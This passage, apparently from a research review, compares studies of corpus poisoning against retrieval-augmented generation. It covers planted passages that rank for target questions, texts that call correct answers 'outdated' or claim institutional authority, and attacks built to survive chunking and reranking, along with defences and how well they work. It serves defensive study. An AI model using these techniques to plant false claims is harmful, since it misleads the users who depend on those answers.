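A planted passage also needs room for the attacker's message. Most of Zhong and colleagues' passages were strings of unrelated words with no message. When each passage had to begin with a fixed conspiracy claim, the share of questions for which Contriever retrieved a planted passage fell from 84% to 12% with one passage, and from 98% to 60% with ten. Ben-Tov and Sharif's figures are more relevant to actual misuse because their passages carry a chosen message.

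#### Attackers who know no questions

Li and colleagues tested an attacker who could not see user queries and optimised passages against samples of the collection instead. With both versions of Contriever, planted passages reached the top 20 for more than 80% of questions in ArguAna and FiQA when they made up 0.01% of the collection. That is about one passage in ArguAna and six in FiQA. The same attack had very little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

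Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, started from a document that already ranked first for some question. Without using the question, they generated a meaningless text whose embedding was close to the document's. On six sets of questions, these texts reached the top 10 for 32–50% of the questions. An older method succeeded for 45–77%, but took longer and produced text that was easier to detect.

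The study's main success rate counts planted text as successful if it ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant document, which is easier when a question has many relevant documents. On one query set, where questions have an average of 95 relevant documents, the success rate was 98%, but only 43% of the planted texts reached the top 10. The lowest-ranked of so many relevant documents can be far below anything a RAG system would put in a prompt. Quora questions have fewer than two relevant documents on average, and the success rate for them was only 4%, although 32% of the planted texts reached the top 10.

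Li, Lupart and colleagues also tested the texts they had made for one retriever on four other ranking models, including rerankers. By the same measure, their texts transferred better than those of the older method on most query sets. However, a crude control that copied the original document and replaced 30% of its tokens at random transferred best of all. Almost any ranking model scores a near-copy of a relevant document highly. Someone who wants to plant a false claim could exploit this by changing one detail in a good page, without knowing anything about the retriever.

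#### Images

The single item with the widest reach was an image made by Zhang and colleagues, which ranked first in image search for more than 21,000 of 25,000 captions. To make it, they needed the embedding model's parameters and 0.4% of the captions, but no access to the other images. They also made images that targeted a single concept, and these were not stopped by known methods for reducing natural hubness, the tendency of some items to be close to many queries.

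*One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) applies the idea to RAG systems that search pictures of document pages. When the attacker knew the models, the planted image always ranked first with the embedding model CLIP-L. With ColPali, it ranked first in 40–60% of cases and reached the top five in 80–100%. The retrieval figures come in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests that they rest on very few cases. The study also includes an attack in which a single image is meant to make the model answer a whole cluster of questions in the same way.

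The main text experiments compare as follows.

| Study | What the attacker has | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Embedding service, exact question | One known question | One item in the top 5 for 94% of questions, each with its own item |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Parameters, exact question | One known question | One passage consistently first |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Parameters, sample questions | Unseen questions on one subject | One passage in the top 10 for over 65%, in one test |
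| Zhong and colleagues | Parameters, 132,803 questions | Unseen questions on any subject | 500 passages reach the top 20 for at least 50% |
| Li and colleagues | Parameters, part of the collection | Unseen questions in one collection | 0.01% of the collection reaches the top 20 for over 80% on Contriever, few on DPR |

The rows use different retrievers and cutoffs, so only large differences between them mean much.

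### Conditions the experiments leave out

Nearly all of these tests use fixed public collections, though Ben-Tov and Sharif include a case study on a real system, and Zhang and colleagues use an image-search application from the database company Pinecone. Adding a passage to a benchmark file is easier than getting a page into a live index and keeping it there. Zhong and colleagues note that their passages would also have to get past spam filters and moderators.

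Most of the experiments also stop at the first search. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test hybrid search or rerankers, either of which might weaken their attack. BM25's resistance to the broad attack suggests that hybrid search could help against texts aimed at many questions, but it may help less against a text that contains the user's exact words.

The tests also assume a single attacker. If several people target the same question, their texts compete with each other as well as with the clean documents. A planted text that easily beats the fifth-best clean document might lose to five other optimised texts. All the retrieved text in the user's prompt could then be planted.

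Finally, collections and retrievers change after the attack. New documents can displace a planted item, but none of the main experiments tracks how long one keeps its place over weeks or months. An operator who changes embedding models has to recompute every embedding, which, judging by the transfer results, would remove some optimised items from the top five and leave others there, depending on the two models. A well-written false page on the right subject would probably stay in the top five, since its ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one model.

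## Experiments that vary depth, chunking, reranking and sources

Most retrieval experiments vary the planted text and keep the search system fixed. But operators can choose how many chunks to pass to the model, how to split documents into chunks, whether to rerank and which collections to search. Several studies from 2026 vary these settings, and some also measure how the planted text affects the model's answer.

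### A grid of 432 configurations

Pereira and colleagues tested 432 configurations, covering every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k (2, 3 and 5), two chunk sizes, two overlaps, two language models and three arrangements of databases. The retrievers were BM25, a dense model called BGE, and a graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents. They used 100 pairs of similar questions, each with one question from HotpotQA, where answers need facts from several documents, and one from MS MARCO. For each question, they planted a paragraph supporting a wrong answer.

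They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each setting changes a result on average when the others stay the same. A value of 0.042 means a change of 4.2 percentage points. Their tables list only the five largest effects on each measure, so a dash in the table below means an effect smaller than 0.040 for exposure, 0.060 for correct answers and 0.044 for attack success.

| Change | Exposure | Correct answers | Attack success |
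|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3 instead of 2 | +0.042 | – | – |
| k = 5 instead of 2 | +0.092 | – | – |
| Dense retriever instead of BM25 | −0.040 | +0.098 | −0.073 |
| Graph retriever instead of BM25 | −0.170 | +0.065 | −0.143 |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −0.103 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | – | −0.088 | +0.169 |
| Second database, clean | – | +0.060 | −0.044 |
| Planted text in the second database too | – | −0.066 | +0.062 |

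Exposure can't fall when k grows and the ranking stays fixed, so only the size of the increase is informative. That increase is an average over very different cases. On HotpotQA, exposure was already close to its maximum at the larger values of k, so it had little room to rise. Attack success rose less than exposure did, probably because a longer list also adds clean passages.

The choice of language model affected attack success more than any retrieval setting. gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer 17 points more often than Llama 4 Scout and declined to answer 8 points less often. The graph retriever raised the share of questions that the models declined to answer by 7.8 points, so part of its protection came from leaving more questions unanswered.

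The comparison between retrievers is less reliable than the one between depths. Each planted paragraph opened with a sentence containing both the question and the false claim, then repeated the question's key words. BM25 scores shared words, so this text suits it almost perfectly. Text optimised for a dense retriever can reverse the result, as it did when Contriever returned planted passages for nearly every question and BM25 returned none.

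Planted text that copies the question's words doesn't always rank higher under BM25 than under dense retrieval. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents per question, each containing the full question and an unrelated instruction. On the medical collection NFCorpus, BM25 put at least one planted document in the top ten for 87.6% of questions, compared with 98.8% for a small BGE model. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, both figures were 100%. The 4-point advantage of dense retrieval in the grid is therefore a poor basis for choosing a retriever.

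#### Copies of the collection

When Pereira and colleagues used two databases, the second held the same documents as the first. A clean copy raised correct answers by 6.0 points and lowered attack success by 4.4 points. When the copy also contained planted text, adding the coefficients gives 0.6 points fewer correct answers and 1.8 points more attack success than with a single database containing planted text. The deciding factor was apparently the ratio of clean to planted copies.

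The clean copy pushed the best planted chunk 1.7 places down the list but changed exposure by less than 4 points. So it seems to have worked mainly by giving the model more clean text to set against the false claim, which still reached the prompt. An independent source might do better than a duplicate, because it could contain evidence that the first database lacks, but the experiment doesn't test this.

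*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, by three of the same researchers, tested 108 configurations with the false claim spread thinly over five paragraphs. Depth had a larger effect than before, with exposure rising by 8.2 points at k = 3 and 14.1 at k = 5, and attack success rising by 7.6 points at k = 5. Planting text in both databases raised attack success by 11.0 points, while a clean copy lowered it by 8.4. The graph retriever's effect on exposure shrank from 17.0 points to 6.8.

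Retrieving more passages didn't improve the answers either. Correct answers fell by 2.1 points at k = 3 and changed by less than that at k = 5. Raising k so that true passages would outweigh the false ones would not have helped here.

### Splitting documents into chunks

Pereira and colleagues compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens and overlaps of 64 and 100 tokens. They found no consistent difference in exposure, correct answers or attack success. A planted paragraph would normally fit inside one chunk at either size, so these settings were unlikely to split it.

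*Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), which describes an attack on whole topics, reports a similar result with longer documents. Splitting them into 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap raised the retrieval rate of planted text by 0.3 to 1.1 points and attack success by at most 0.4 points. The overlap may have given the longer documents extra chances to be retrieved. These settings are ordinary. Microsoft recommends 512 tokens with a 25% overlap for Azure AI Search, and Google's RAG Engine and the software library LlamaIndex default to 1,024 tokens. At sizes like these, chunking offers hardly any protection against planted text that fits in one chunk.

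### Why earlier attacks failed in a longer pipeline

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect. They ran three published attacks on three datasets and six language models, first with a retriever alone and then with chunking and a reranker added. They also designed a new attack, CRCP, for the whole pipeline. The table shows attack success for GPT-4o on Natural Questions.

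| Attack | Retriever alone | Chunking and reranking added |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% |

Across all models and datasets, the three earlier attacks succeeded on 84–96% of questions with a retriever alone and on 12–37% in the longer pipeline. CRCP succeeded on 89–96% in the longer pipeline. The added steps barely changed accuracy without planted text, which averaged 49.0% with a retriever alone and 49.3% in the longer pipeline over the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

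According to Nie and colleagues, the collapse occurred because the earlier attacks optimised a whole document, while the system scores each chunk separately. Suppose a planted page about the library mentions Saturday in its first paragraph and gives the wrong hours in its fourth. The whole page matches a question about Saturday hours and contains the false answer. If the system splits the page by paragraph, the first chunk matches the question but doesn't answer it, and the fourth gives hours without saying which day they apply to.

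A reranker then favours passages that coherently answer the question. A planted chunk can pass the retriever because its wording moves its embedding closer to the question's, but still rank low after reranking if it gives no clear answer. CRCP gets around both obstacles by making each part of the document relevant and complete on its own, and testing it with models of the same type as the victim's reranker.

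To measure the loss from splitting, Nie and colleagues divided the retrieval score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio was between 0.30 and 0.34 for the three earlier attacks and 0.81 for CRCP. But 128 characters is only about 20 words, and even their largest chunks, at 512 characters, are roughly a quarter of the size Microsoft recommends.

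The low ratio for PoisonedRAG is also surprising. Nie and colleagues say the attack puts the target question in the planted document. Unless a chunk boundary splits the question, one small chunk should consist almost entirely of it and score very highly. A two-thirds drop in score is hard to reconcile with this, and with Sung and colleagues' finding that copied questions are retrieved almost every time.

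#### Chunking and reranking together

The main comparison adds chunking and reranking at the same time, so it can't show which step stopped the earlier attacks. A figure compares the attacks in four configurations, but the text gives no numbers for it, only the observation that CRCP hardly degrades.

The CRCP experiments vary chunk size separately, always with a reranker present. When the system embeds each chunk independently, the attack succeeds roughly 80–86% of the time with 128-character chunks and 88–94% with 512-character chunks. Under late chunking, where the embedding model reads the whole document before the system divides it, the figures are about 70–77% and 87–94%. Very small chunks therefore weaken even an attack designed for them, but not enough to be a reliable defense.

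The preprint is also inconsistent about why CRCP works. In the text, the part of the attack that targets the reranker is described as the most important, and removing the coherence part is said to lower success by 19 points. In the table, removing the coherence part lowers success by 49 points, from 92% to 43%, while removing the reranker part lowers it to 56%. The text also reports success of at least 91.5% for any reranker weight between 1 and 3, but the table shows about 72% at a weight of 1. The tables are also inconsistent with each other, because reducing the weight from 2 to 0.5 gives 45% success with GPT-4o, which is lower than the 56% for removing the reranker part altogether.

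These errors concern the explanation of CRCP more than the drop in the earlier attacks, which is large and appears for every model. They are still a reason to wait for a replication before trusting the exact figures.

#### Existing defences

Nie and colleagues tested CRCP against four published defences. InstructRAG has the model explain how the retrieved passages support its answer, AstuteRAG combines the passages with information the model learned in training, SeCon-RAG filters passages by meaning and checks them for conflicts, and TrustRAG filters them using clusters of similar documents. The defences lowered attack success by 7 to 30 percentage points, to between 65% and 86%, depending on the model and dataset.

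No defence was best in every test. SeCon-RAG produced the lowest figure, 65% for DeepSeek-R1 on HotpotQA, but TrustRAG did better for GPT-4o on Natural Questions, with 69% against SeCon-RAG's 78%. Nie and colleagues suggest that defences based on agreement between documents fail because CRCP needs only one passage to rank first. They don't report accuracy on clean questions for any of the four defences, so the results don't show how much, if at all, the defences reduce it.

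### Reranking and hybrid search measured separately

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) isolates the effect of the reranker. It planted one fluent document for each of 3,452 questions in a collection of 361,000 passages. The attacker had access to the parameters of the dense retriever, Contriever, but did not account for the other components in the first test.

| Pipeline | Exposure@5 | Exposure@10 | Attack success |
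|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Dense retriever and reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid with BM25 | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Hybrid and reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

The reranker lowered Exposure@5 by 14 points and attack success by 11, and added 120 milliseconds per query. Hybrid search alone helped less, but using both worked better than using either one. Two larger rerankers lowered Exposure@10 slightly further, to between 68% and 69%.

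When Qian optimised the planted text against the same reranker, Exposure@10 recovered from 73.2% to 79.4%, and attack success from 46.8% to 51.2%. With hybrid search and reranking together, they recovered less, to 71.6% and 44.1%. An attacker has to guess which reranker an operator uses, so the real benefit probably lies between the figures with and without this optimisation. Qian didn't optimise against the larger rerankers.

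This reduction is useful but much smaller than the collapse Nie and colleagues found. The studies differ in more than the reranker. With a retriever alone, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 86–93% of Natural Questions in Nie and colleagues' tests and on 48% in Qian's. In Qian's tests, the attacker planted a single document and GPT-4 judged whether the answer endorsed the false claim. The fluent text in Qian's attack may also have been harder for the reranker to distinguish from a genuine answer.

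A reranker protects against planted text only if it can exclude passages from the prompt. *Confundo* (2026) tested a reranker that only reordered chunks that were going into the prompt anyway. This had limited effect. The paper's own attack succeeded on 78% of questions and the next best attack on 55%. Sung and colleagues tried maximal marginal relevance, a reordering method that penalises passages similar to those already chosen. It chose from 50 candidates, so it could have kept planted text out of the top ten, but exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. The method always picks the most relevant candidate first, which can be a planted one.

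Qian also tested how much a larger clean collection dilutes the attack. As the collection grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, Exposure@10 fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and attack success fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. One small reranker reduced exposure by about the same amount.

### Clean answer accuracy as k grows

A larger k makes the right passage more likely to reach the model. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured this over the same range Pereira and colleagues used. As k increased from 2 to 5, the share of questions for which the system found the right passage rose from 72.6% to 83.4%. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, peaked at k = 3 and then declined.

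Other studies found similar best values of k. *Confundo* performed best at k = 3, and *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) performed best at k = 3 in one specialist scientific field and k = 5 in another. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (2025) tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 passages. On two of its four benchmarks, performance rose and then fell. On a third it kept rising, but going from 5 passages to 15 added only 1.29 points. On the fourth it fell and then rose. The study recommends k = 5 as a good general choice.

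Harder questions can need more retrieved passages. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025) examined a system that searches several times per question. Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, to 5 gave no further gain on PopQA or HotpotQA but still helped on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which, like HotpotQA, requires combining facts. *AuthTrace* (2026) tested questions about collections written by a single author, whose passages often share themes. Answers kept improving from k = 5 to k = 15 even though a growing share of the passages didn't support them. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) found that performance levelled off at k = 10.

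The usual explanation for a decline is distraction. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) shows that passages irrelevant to a question differ in how strongly they lead a model to a wrong answer, and that a given passage has a similar effect across models. A passage that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question can therefore do more harm than an obviously unrelated one. Training models on strongly distracting passages raised accuracy by up to 7.5% compared with ordinary RAG training data, which suggests that training can partly correct the weakness.

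In *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026), a study of combustion science, the model answered about 70% of questions correctly when the system retrieved the exact source segment. This was 17 points below the study's theoretical ceiling. The researchers attribute the gap to the other retrieved segments, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out other differences between the questions as a cause.

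Performance can fall with more passages for reasons other than distraction. On two benchmarks of difficult science and mathematics questions, *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* traced the fall after k = 10 to the model returning blank outputs when it received more passages. A different model might not have this fault, so the best k for one system is weak evidence about the best k for another.

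The choice of measure also matters. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) varied k from 4 to 200 on 50 questions that require several pieces of evidence. It counted an answer only if it was correct and cited the right evidence. By this standard, k = 4 was best for all three models, although the top four chunks contained all the evidence needed for only 14% of the questions. Larger values retrieved more of the evidence, but the models became worse at citing it. With only 50 questions, the ranking of neighbouring values of k is uncertain.

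### Trading recall against exposure

Raising k from 3 to 5 added 5.0 points of exposure in Pereira and colleagues' grid, and 5.9 points when the claim was spread over five paragraphs. In the clean test, the same increase retrieved more of the right passages but produced worse answers. These results come from different systems, so the figures can't be subtracted from each other. But an operator whose own tests show no gain beyond k = 3 has no reason to accept the extra exposure.

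Choosing how many results to retrieve (k) is harder when retrieving more still improves answers. *SentAttack* (2026) gives the usual range of k as 5 to 10. In Qian's system without a reranker, going from the top five to the top ten raised exposure from 76.8% to 84.6%. That increase may be justified for a question that needs evidence from several documents, particularly if few outsiders can write to the collection.

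*Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) comes closest to measuring, on one system, both the benefit and the harm of retrieving more passages. It uses a fact-checking collection that contains misleading documents. The system received a misleading document for 21.3% of claims when it retrieved one passage and for 44.8% when it retrieved five. The study reports that overall accuracy fell as this exposure rose, so the extra true evidence evidently didn't make up for the misleading documents.

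An operator can also lower exposure by rejecting chunks, which reduces recall in a different way. Sung and colleagues tested a rule that rejects any document containing too large a share of the question's words, with rare words counting more. They used NDCG@10 to measure how much the rule harmed ranking quality on clean collections.

| Rule | SciFact: exposure | SciFact: clean NDCG@10 | NFCorpus: exposure | NFCorpus: clean NDCG@10 |
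|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, full question copied | 100% | 0.465 | 91.0% | 0.267 |
| Reject at 95% of words, full question copied | 0% | 0.440 | 0% | 0.134 |
| Reject at 95% of words, four words copied | 78.0% | 0.440 | 22.3% | 0.134 |
| Reject at 40% of words, four words copied | 5.3% | 0.082 | 0.3% | 0.065 |

On SciFact, the lenient rule stops full copies of the question with almost no loss of clean ranking quality, but an attacker who copies only four words usually gets past it. The strict rule stops most four-word copies too, but it cuts clean ranking quality by more than four-fifths. On NFCorpus, even the lenient rule halves clean ranking quality, because questions there have only 2.5 usable words on average and a relevant document often contains all of them.

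An operator who tracks only exposure, meaning whether search returns any planted text, can also miss damage to recall. When Sung and colleagues planted one copy of each SciFact question, hybrid search returned planted text every time, so exposure couldn't rise further. But planting five copies instead of one lowered the share of questions with any relevant document in the top ten from 64.7% to 54.7%.

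The table below compares the measured effects on answers with those on exposure. Unless otherwise noted, the answer figures come from collections without planted text.

| Setting | Effect on answer quality | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| k from 2 to 5 | Best at 3, then declines (*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) | +9.2 points (Pereira and colleagues); +14.1 with the claim spread over five paragraphs (*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*) |
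| k from 5 to 10 | Levels off or declines on several benchmarks, still rises on others | +7.8 points (Qian) |
| Chunk size, 512 or 768 tokens | No consistent change, measured under attack (Pereira and colleagues) | No consistent change (Pereira and colleagues) |
| Overlap, 64 or 100 tokens | No consistent change, measured under attack (Pereira and colleagues) | No consistent change (Pereira and colleagues) |
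| Reranker alone | No study found | −14.4 points at k = 5 (Qian) |
| Chunking and reranker together | 49.0% before, 49.3% after (Nie and colleagues) | No study found; attack success fell from 84–96% to 12–37% for earlier attacks (Nie and colleagues) |
| Second database, clean copy | +6.0 points, measured under attack (Pereira and colleagues) | Less than 4 points (Pereira and colleagues) |
| Second database, independent source | No study found | No study found |

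## Experiments on how retrieved planted text changes the answer

Planted text that reaches the prompt may not change the answer, because the model also draws on the clean passages there and on what it learned in training. When planted text only states a false claim, the attacker's success rate roughly follows the share of the context that is planted. If the text also discredits the other passages or claims authority, a single planted passage is often enough to change the answer.

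### Five planted texts for five places

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment in *PoisonedRAG* that several later studies use as a baseline. Their attack requires the planted text to enter the top k for the target question, and the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when that text is the only passage it reads. Each planted text contains the question itself, to meet the first condition, and a short passage that states the false answer, to meet the second. In the main version, the attacker can't see the collection, the retriever or the language model.

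The researchers chose 100 factual questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts per question. The Natural Questions collection held 2,681,468 clean passages. The system used Contriever to retrieve five passages and passed them to PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. PaLM 2 answered 70% of the questions correctly before the attack, and gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions after it. The attack succeeded on 99% of the HotpotQA questions and 91% of the MS MARCO questions. Across the eight models tested on Natural Questions, its success rate ranged from 88% to 97%.

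Five planted texts are a tiny share of 2.7 million, but the model receives only five retrieved passages, and on average 96% of those were planted. The 97% figure therefore describes a model given almost no text except the false claim.

Two control attacks tested the parts of the planted text separately. On Natural Questions, copies of the question alone filled every retrieval place, but the attacker's answer appeared just 3% of the time. The false passage alone filled 48% of the places and produced the attacker's answer on 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone filled 99% of the places and produced the attacker's answer every time.

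The success rates are slightly too high because they count any answer that contains the attacker's phrase. Some planted texts set their claim in an alternate universe, and GPT-4 sometimes repeated the claim with that qualification and then gave the real answer. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's answers by hand, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

More elaborate systems gave the attacker's answer somewhat less often. Self-RAG, which trains the model to judge the passages it uses, gave it for 73–87% of questions. CRAG, which first grades passages for relevance, gave it for 74–78%. Grading for relevance can't help much when the planted text is highly relevant. An agent that ran its own searches gave the attacker's answer for 52–72% of questions.

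### When clean passages outnumber planted ones

Zou and colleagues also kept k at five and varied how many of the five passages were planted.

| Planted passages | Context share | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 40% | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

On every dataset, the attack succeeded more often when a larger share of the retrieved passages was planted, but the first planted passage had the largest effect. When only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the model still gave the attacker's answer about half the time. A second planted passage raised the success rate by 10 to 28 percentage points, and later ones usually added less.

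A clean passage may not contain the right answer, however. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had GPT-4o-mini judge the relevance of the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions in an unattacked system. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant. So if one of five passages is planted, only one or two of the others may contradict it, while the rest don't address the question. The ratio of false to correct passages probably matters more than the ratio of planted to clean ones.

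When Zou and colleagues raised k to 50 with five planted texts, about 10% of the retrieved passages were planted, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. The extra clean passages must account for the drop, either because some contradicted the false claim or because the prompt became much longer. But the attack still succeeded 41% of the time, which is a poor result for a defence that gives the model ten times as much to read, and the success rate rose again when the attacker planted more texts.

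### One text that discredits the others

Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the results, a condition they consider unrealistic. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question. The text describes the correct answer as outdated and presents the false one as current. The attacker must therefore know the correct answer, which is rarely difficult for a factual question. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text in more natural prose.

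The experiments tested both versions of CorruptRAG on 100 questions from each of the same three datasets, with four GPT models and k = 5. The attack succeeded on 84–98% of questions, depending on the model, dataset and version. Deleting any one of four key words, such as "outdated" or "latest", lowered success by at most six points, so the attack doesn't depend on any one of them.

Their comparison also shows that they overstate the weakness of PoisonedRAG. In the version that needs no access to the retriever, one PoisonedRAG text among five retrieved passages succeeded on 52–83% of questions, so a plain false claim doesn't need a majority of the passages.

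The attack succeeds much less often when several passages state the right answer. For each question, the researchers added five texts supporting the correct answer and raised k to 10. The table gives the attack's success rate with GPT-4o-mini before and after these changes.

| One planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
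| CorruptRAG, first version | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

The plain claim nearly disappeared from the answers, while CorruptRAG still succeeded on about three-quarters of the questions. The study doesn't report how often the planted text stayed in the top ten after the additions, so less frequent retrieval may explain a little of the drop. CorruptRAG's success rates also stayed similar as the number of retrieved passages (k) rose from 5 to 30, although its text made up only about 3% of the passages at k = 30.

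One likely reason is that CorruptRAG's planted text describes the other passages in advance. If a planted text contains a warning that many sources still give an old answer, each correct passage that follows seems to confirm the warning, so adding correct passages does little to weaken the planted claim.

The five added texts are more useful as an experiment than as a defence, because an operator would have to know in advance which questions an attacker will target and what the right answers are. Adding an ordinary second copy of the collection requires no such knowledge, but it reduced attack success much less in Pereira and colleagues' tests.

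### One text that claims authority

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, which also plants one text per question. The text connects all the elements of the question in a single chain of evidence, then attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives a recent date. The researchers used Zou and colleagues' questions, the Contriever retriever, k = 5 and six language models. AuthChain succeeded on an average of 87.0% of HotpotQA questions, 81.5% of MS MARCO questions and 77.8% of Natural Questions questions. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 25–69%, depending on the model and dataset.

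The evidence chain and the claim of authority each did worse alone. On MS MARCO and Natural Questions, the text with only the claim of authority reached the top five for 68% and 65% of questions, so it succeeded less often there partly because it was retrieved less often.

#### The same claim at three context shares

*One Shot Dominance* also directly tests how the share of planted text in the context affects the answer. The test used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents. The researchers replaced the correct answer in real documents with a false one, then made a second version of each altered document that added claims of authority. They mixed the altered documents with correct ones in three proportions and measured how often the model gave the false answer.

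| Model | False documents | 50% correct | 67% correct | 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 37.6% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | With authority | 71.7% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 41.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4 | With authority | 55.4% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | With authority | 55.5% | 43.5% | 46.1% |

As the share of correct documents rose from half to three-quarters, the average success of the plain documents fell from 32% to 9%. The average for documents with claims of authority fell only from 61% to 45%, and nearly all of that drop came before the correct share reached 67%. The slight rises for GPT-4 and GPT-4o after that point amount to about three questions each, so they are probably due to chance.

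Of the three models, GPT-4o was the best at rejecting plain false documents, but it did no better than GPT-4 when the documents included claims of authority. Its resistance evidently depended on the documents containing no particular reason to believe them.

Plain claims did worse here than in Zou and colleagues' test, where two planted passages out of five succeeded on 64% of HotpotQA questions. The choice of questions is probably one reason, because a model that already knows the answer has additional evidence against a false claim. But the edited documents also didn't copy the question, and the language models were different, so we can't tell from these figures how much prior knowledge contributed.

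#### Correct documents in the minority

The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which they put documents supporting the right answer among false documents written by GPT-4 and measured how often the model answered correctly. When 75% of the documents were false, GPT-4o still answered 79.7% of the questions correctly, GPT-4 78.1% and GPT-3.5 60.7%. In Zou and colleagues' test, where four of the five passages were planted, the attack succeeded 88–93% of the time. The shares of false text were similar but the results were very different, so the share is a poor predictor of the answer unless the passages are also comparable.

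Rewriting the correct documents as complete chains of evidence raised these three figures to 88.2%, 86.6% and 75.7%. This technique works for honest writers as well as attackers. An operator protects the model better by stating the full question and answer in one place on an official page than by scattering the facts over several pages. In the library example, a chunk that names the library, the day and the hours should compete better with a visitor's comment than a bare table of times would.

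#### Other influences on the model's choice

Earlier conversation can also reduce the effect of planted text. When three rounds of related dialogue preceded the target question, AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%, and PoisonedRAG's fell from 47–69% to 16–27%. The researchers suggest that the dialogue may have contained evidence for the right answer. Most experiments ask isolated questions, so they may overstate the risk in longer chats.

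AstuteRAG, the defence that compares passages with the model's own knowledge, reduced the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text to 0–33%, but AuthChain still succeeded on 11–52% of questions. Under InstructRAG, where the model explains how the passages support its answer, AuthChain succeeded on 25–60%. The study reports accuracy on clean collections with these defences but not without them, so an operator can't tell how much the defences lower it.

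### What this means for limits on context share

If an operator allows only one chunk per document, a planted document that would otherwise fill three of the five places can fill only one. Zou and colleagues' results suggest that this limit could lower the success rate of a plain false claim from 78–84% to 44–54%. It would do little against CorruptRAG or AuthChain, which need only one place.

A planted text that is outnumbered by other passages gains much of its influence because the model reads them all together. If the model instead answered from each passage separately and the system took a vote, claims in the planted text about the other passages could no longer affect the answers drawn from them.

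### Position in the prompt

Many systems put the retrieved passages in the prompt in ranked order, so ranking may also influence the answer by determining where the planted text appears.

Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models tended to overlook information in the middle of a prompt and make better use of the beginning and end, a result known as "lost in the middle". Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) object in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that such tests usually move one relevant passage around among irrelevant ones, whereas real search results often contain several useful passages and several misleading ones.

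They first repeated the artificial test with five passages and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Its accuracy was 82.7% when the relevant passage came last, 80.8% when it came first and 79.0% when it came second. They then added a strongly distracting passage, one that contains no answer but from which the model would very probably try to produce one. This lowered accuracy by about six percentage points on average. Accuracy fell more when the distracting passage came last than when it was in the middle. With the relevant passage first, for example, accuracy was 72.9% when the distracting passage came last and 75.1% when it came third.

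The order of the passages hardly mattered when a real retriever and reranker had selected them. The table shows accuracy on the top five passages, averaged over three question sets.

| Model | Ranked order | Reversed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% |

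Two further orderings, designed around the positions each model favoured, showed no statistically significant improvement over random order. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that search ranks both the best and the most misleading passages near the top, so putting highly ranked passages in the favoured positions helps both kinds. With dense retrieval, more than 60% of questions had at least one strongly distracting passage in the top ten.

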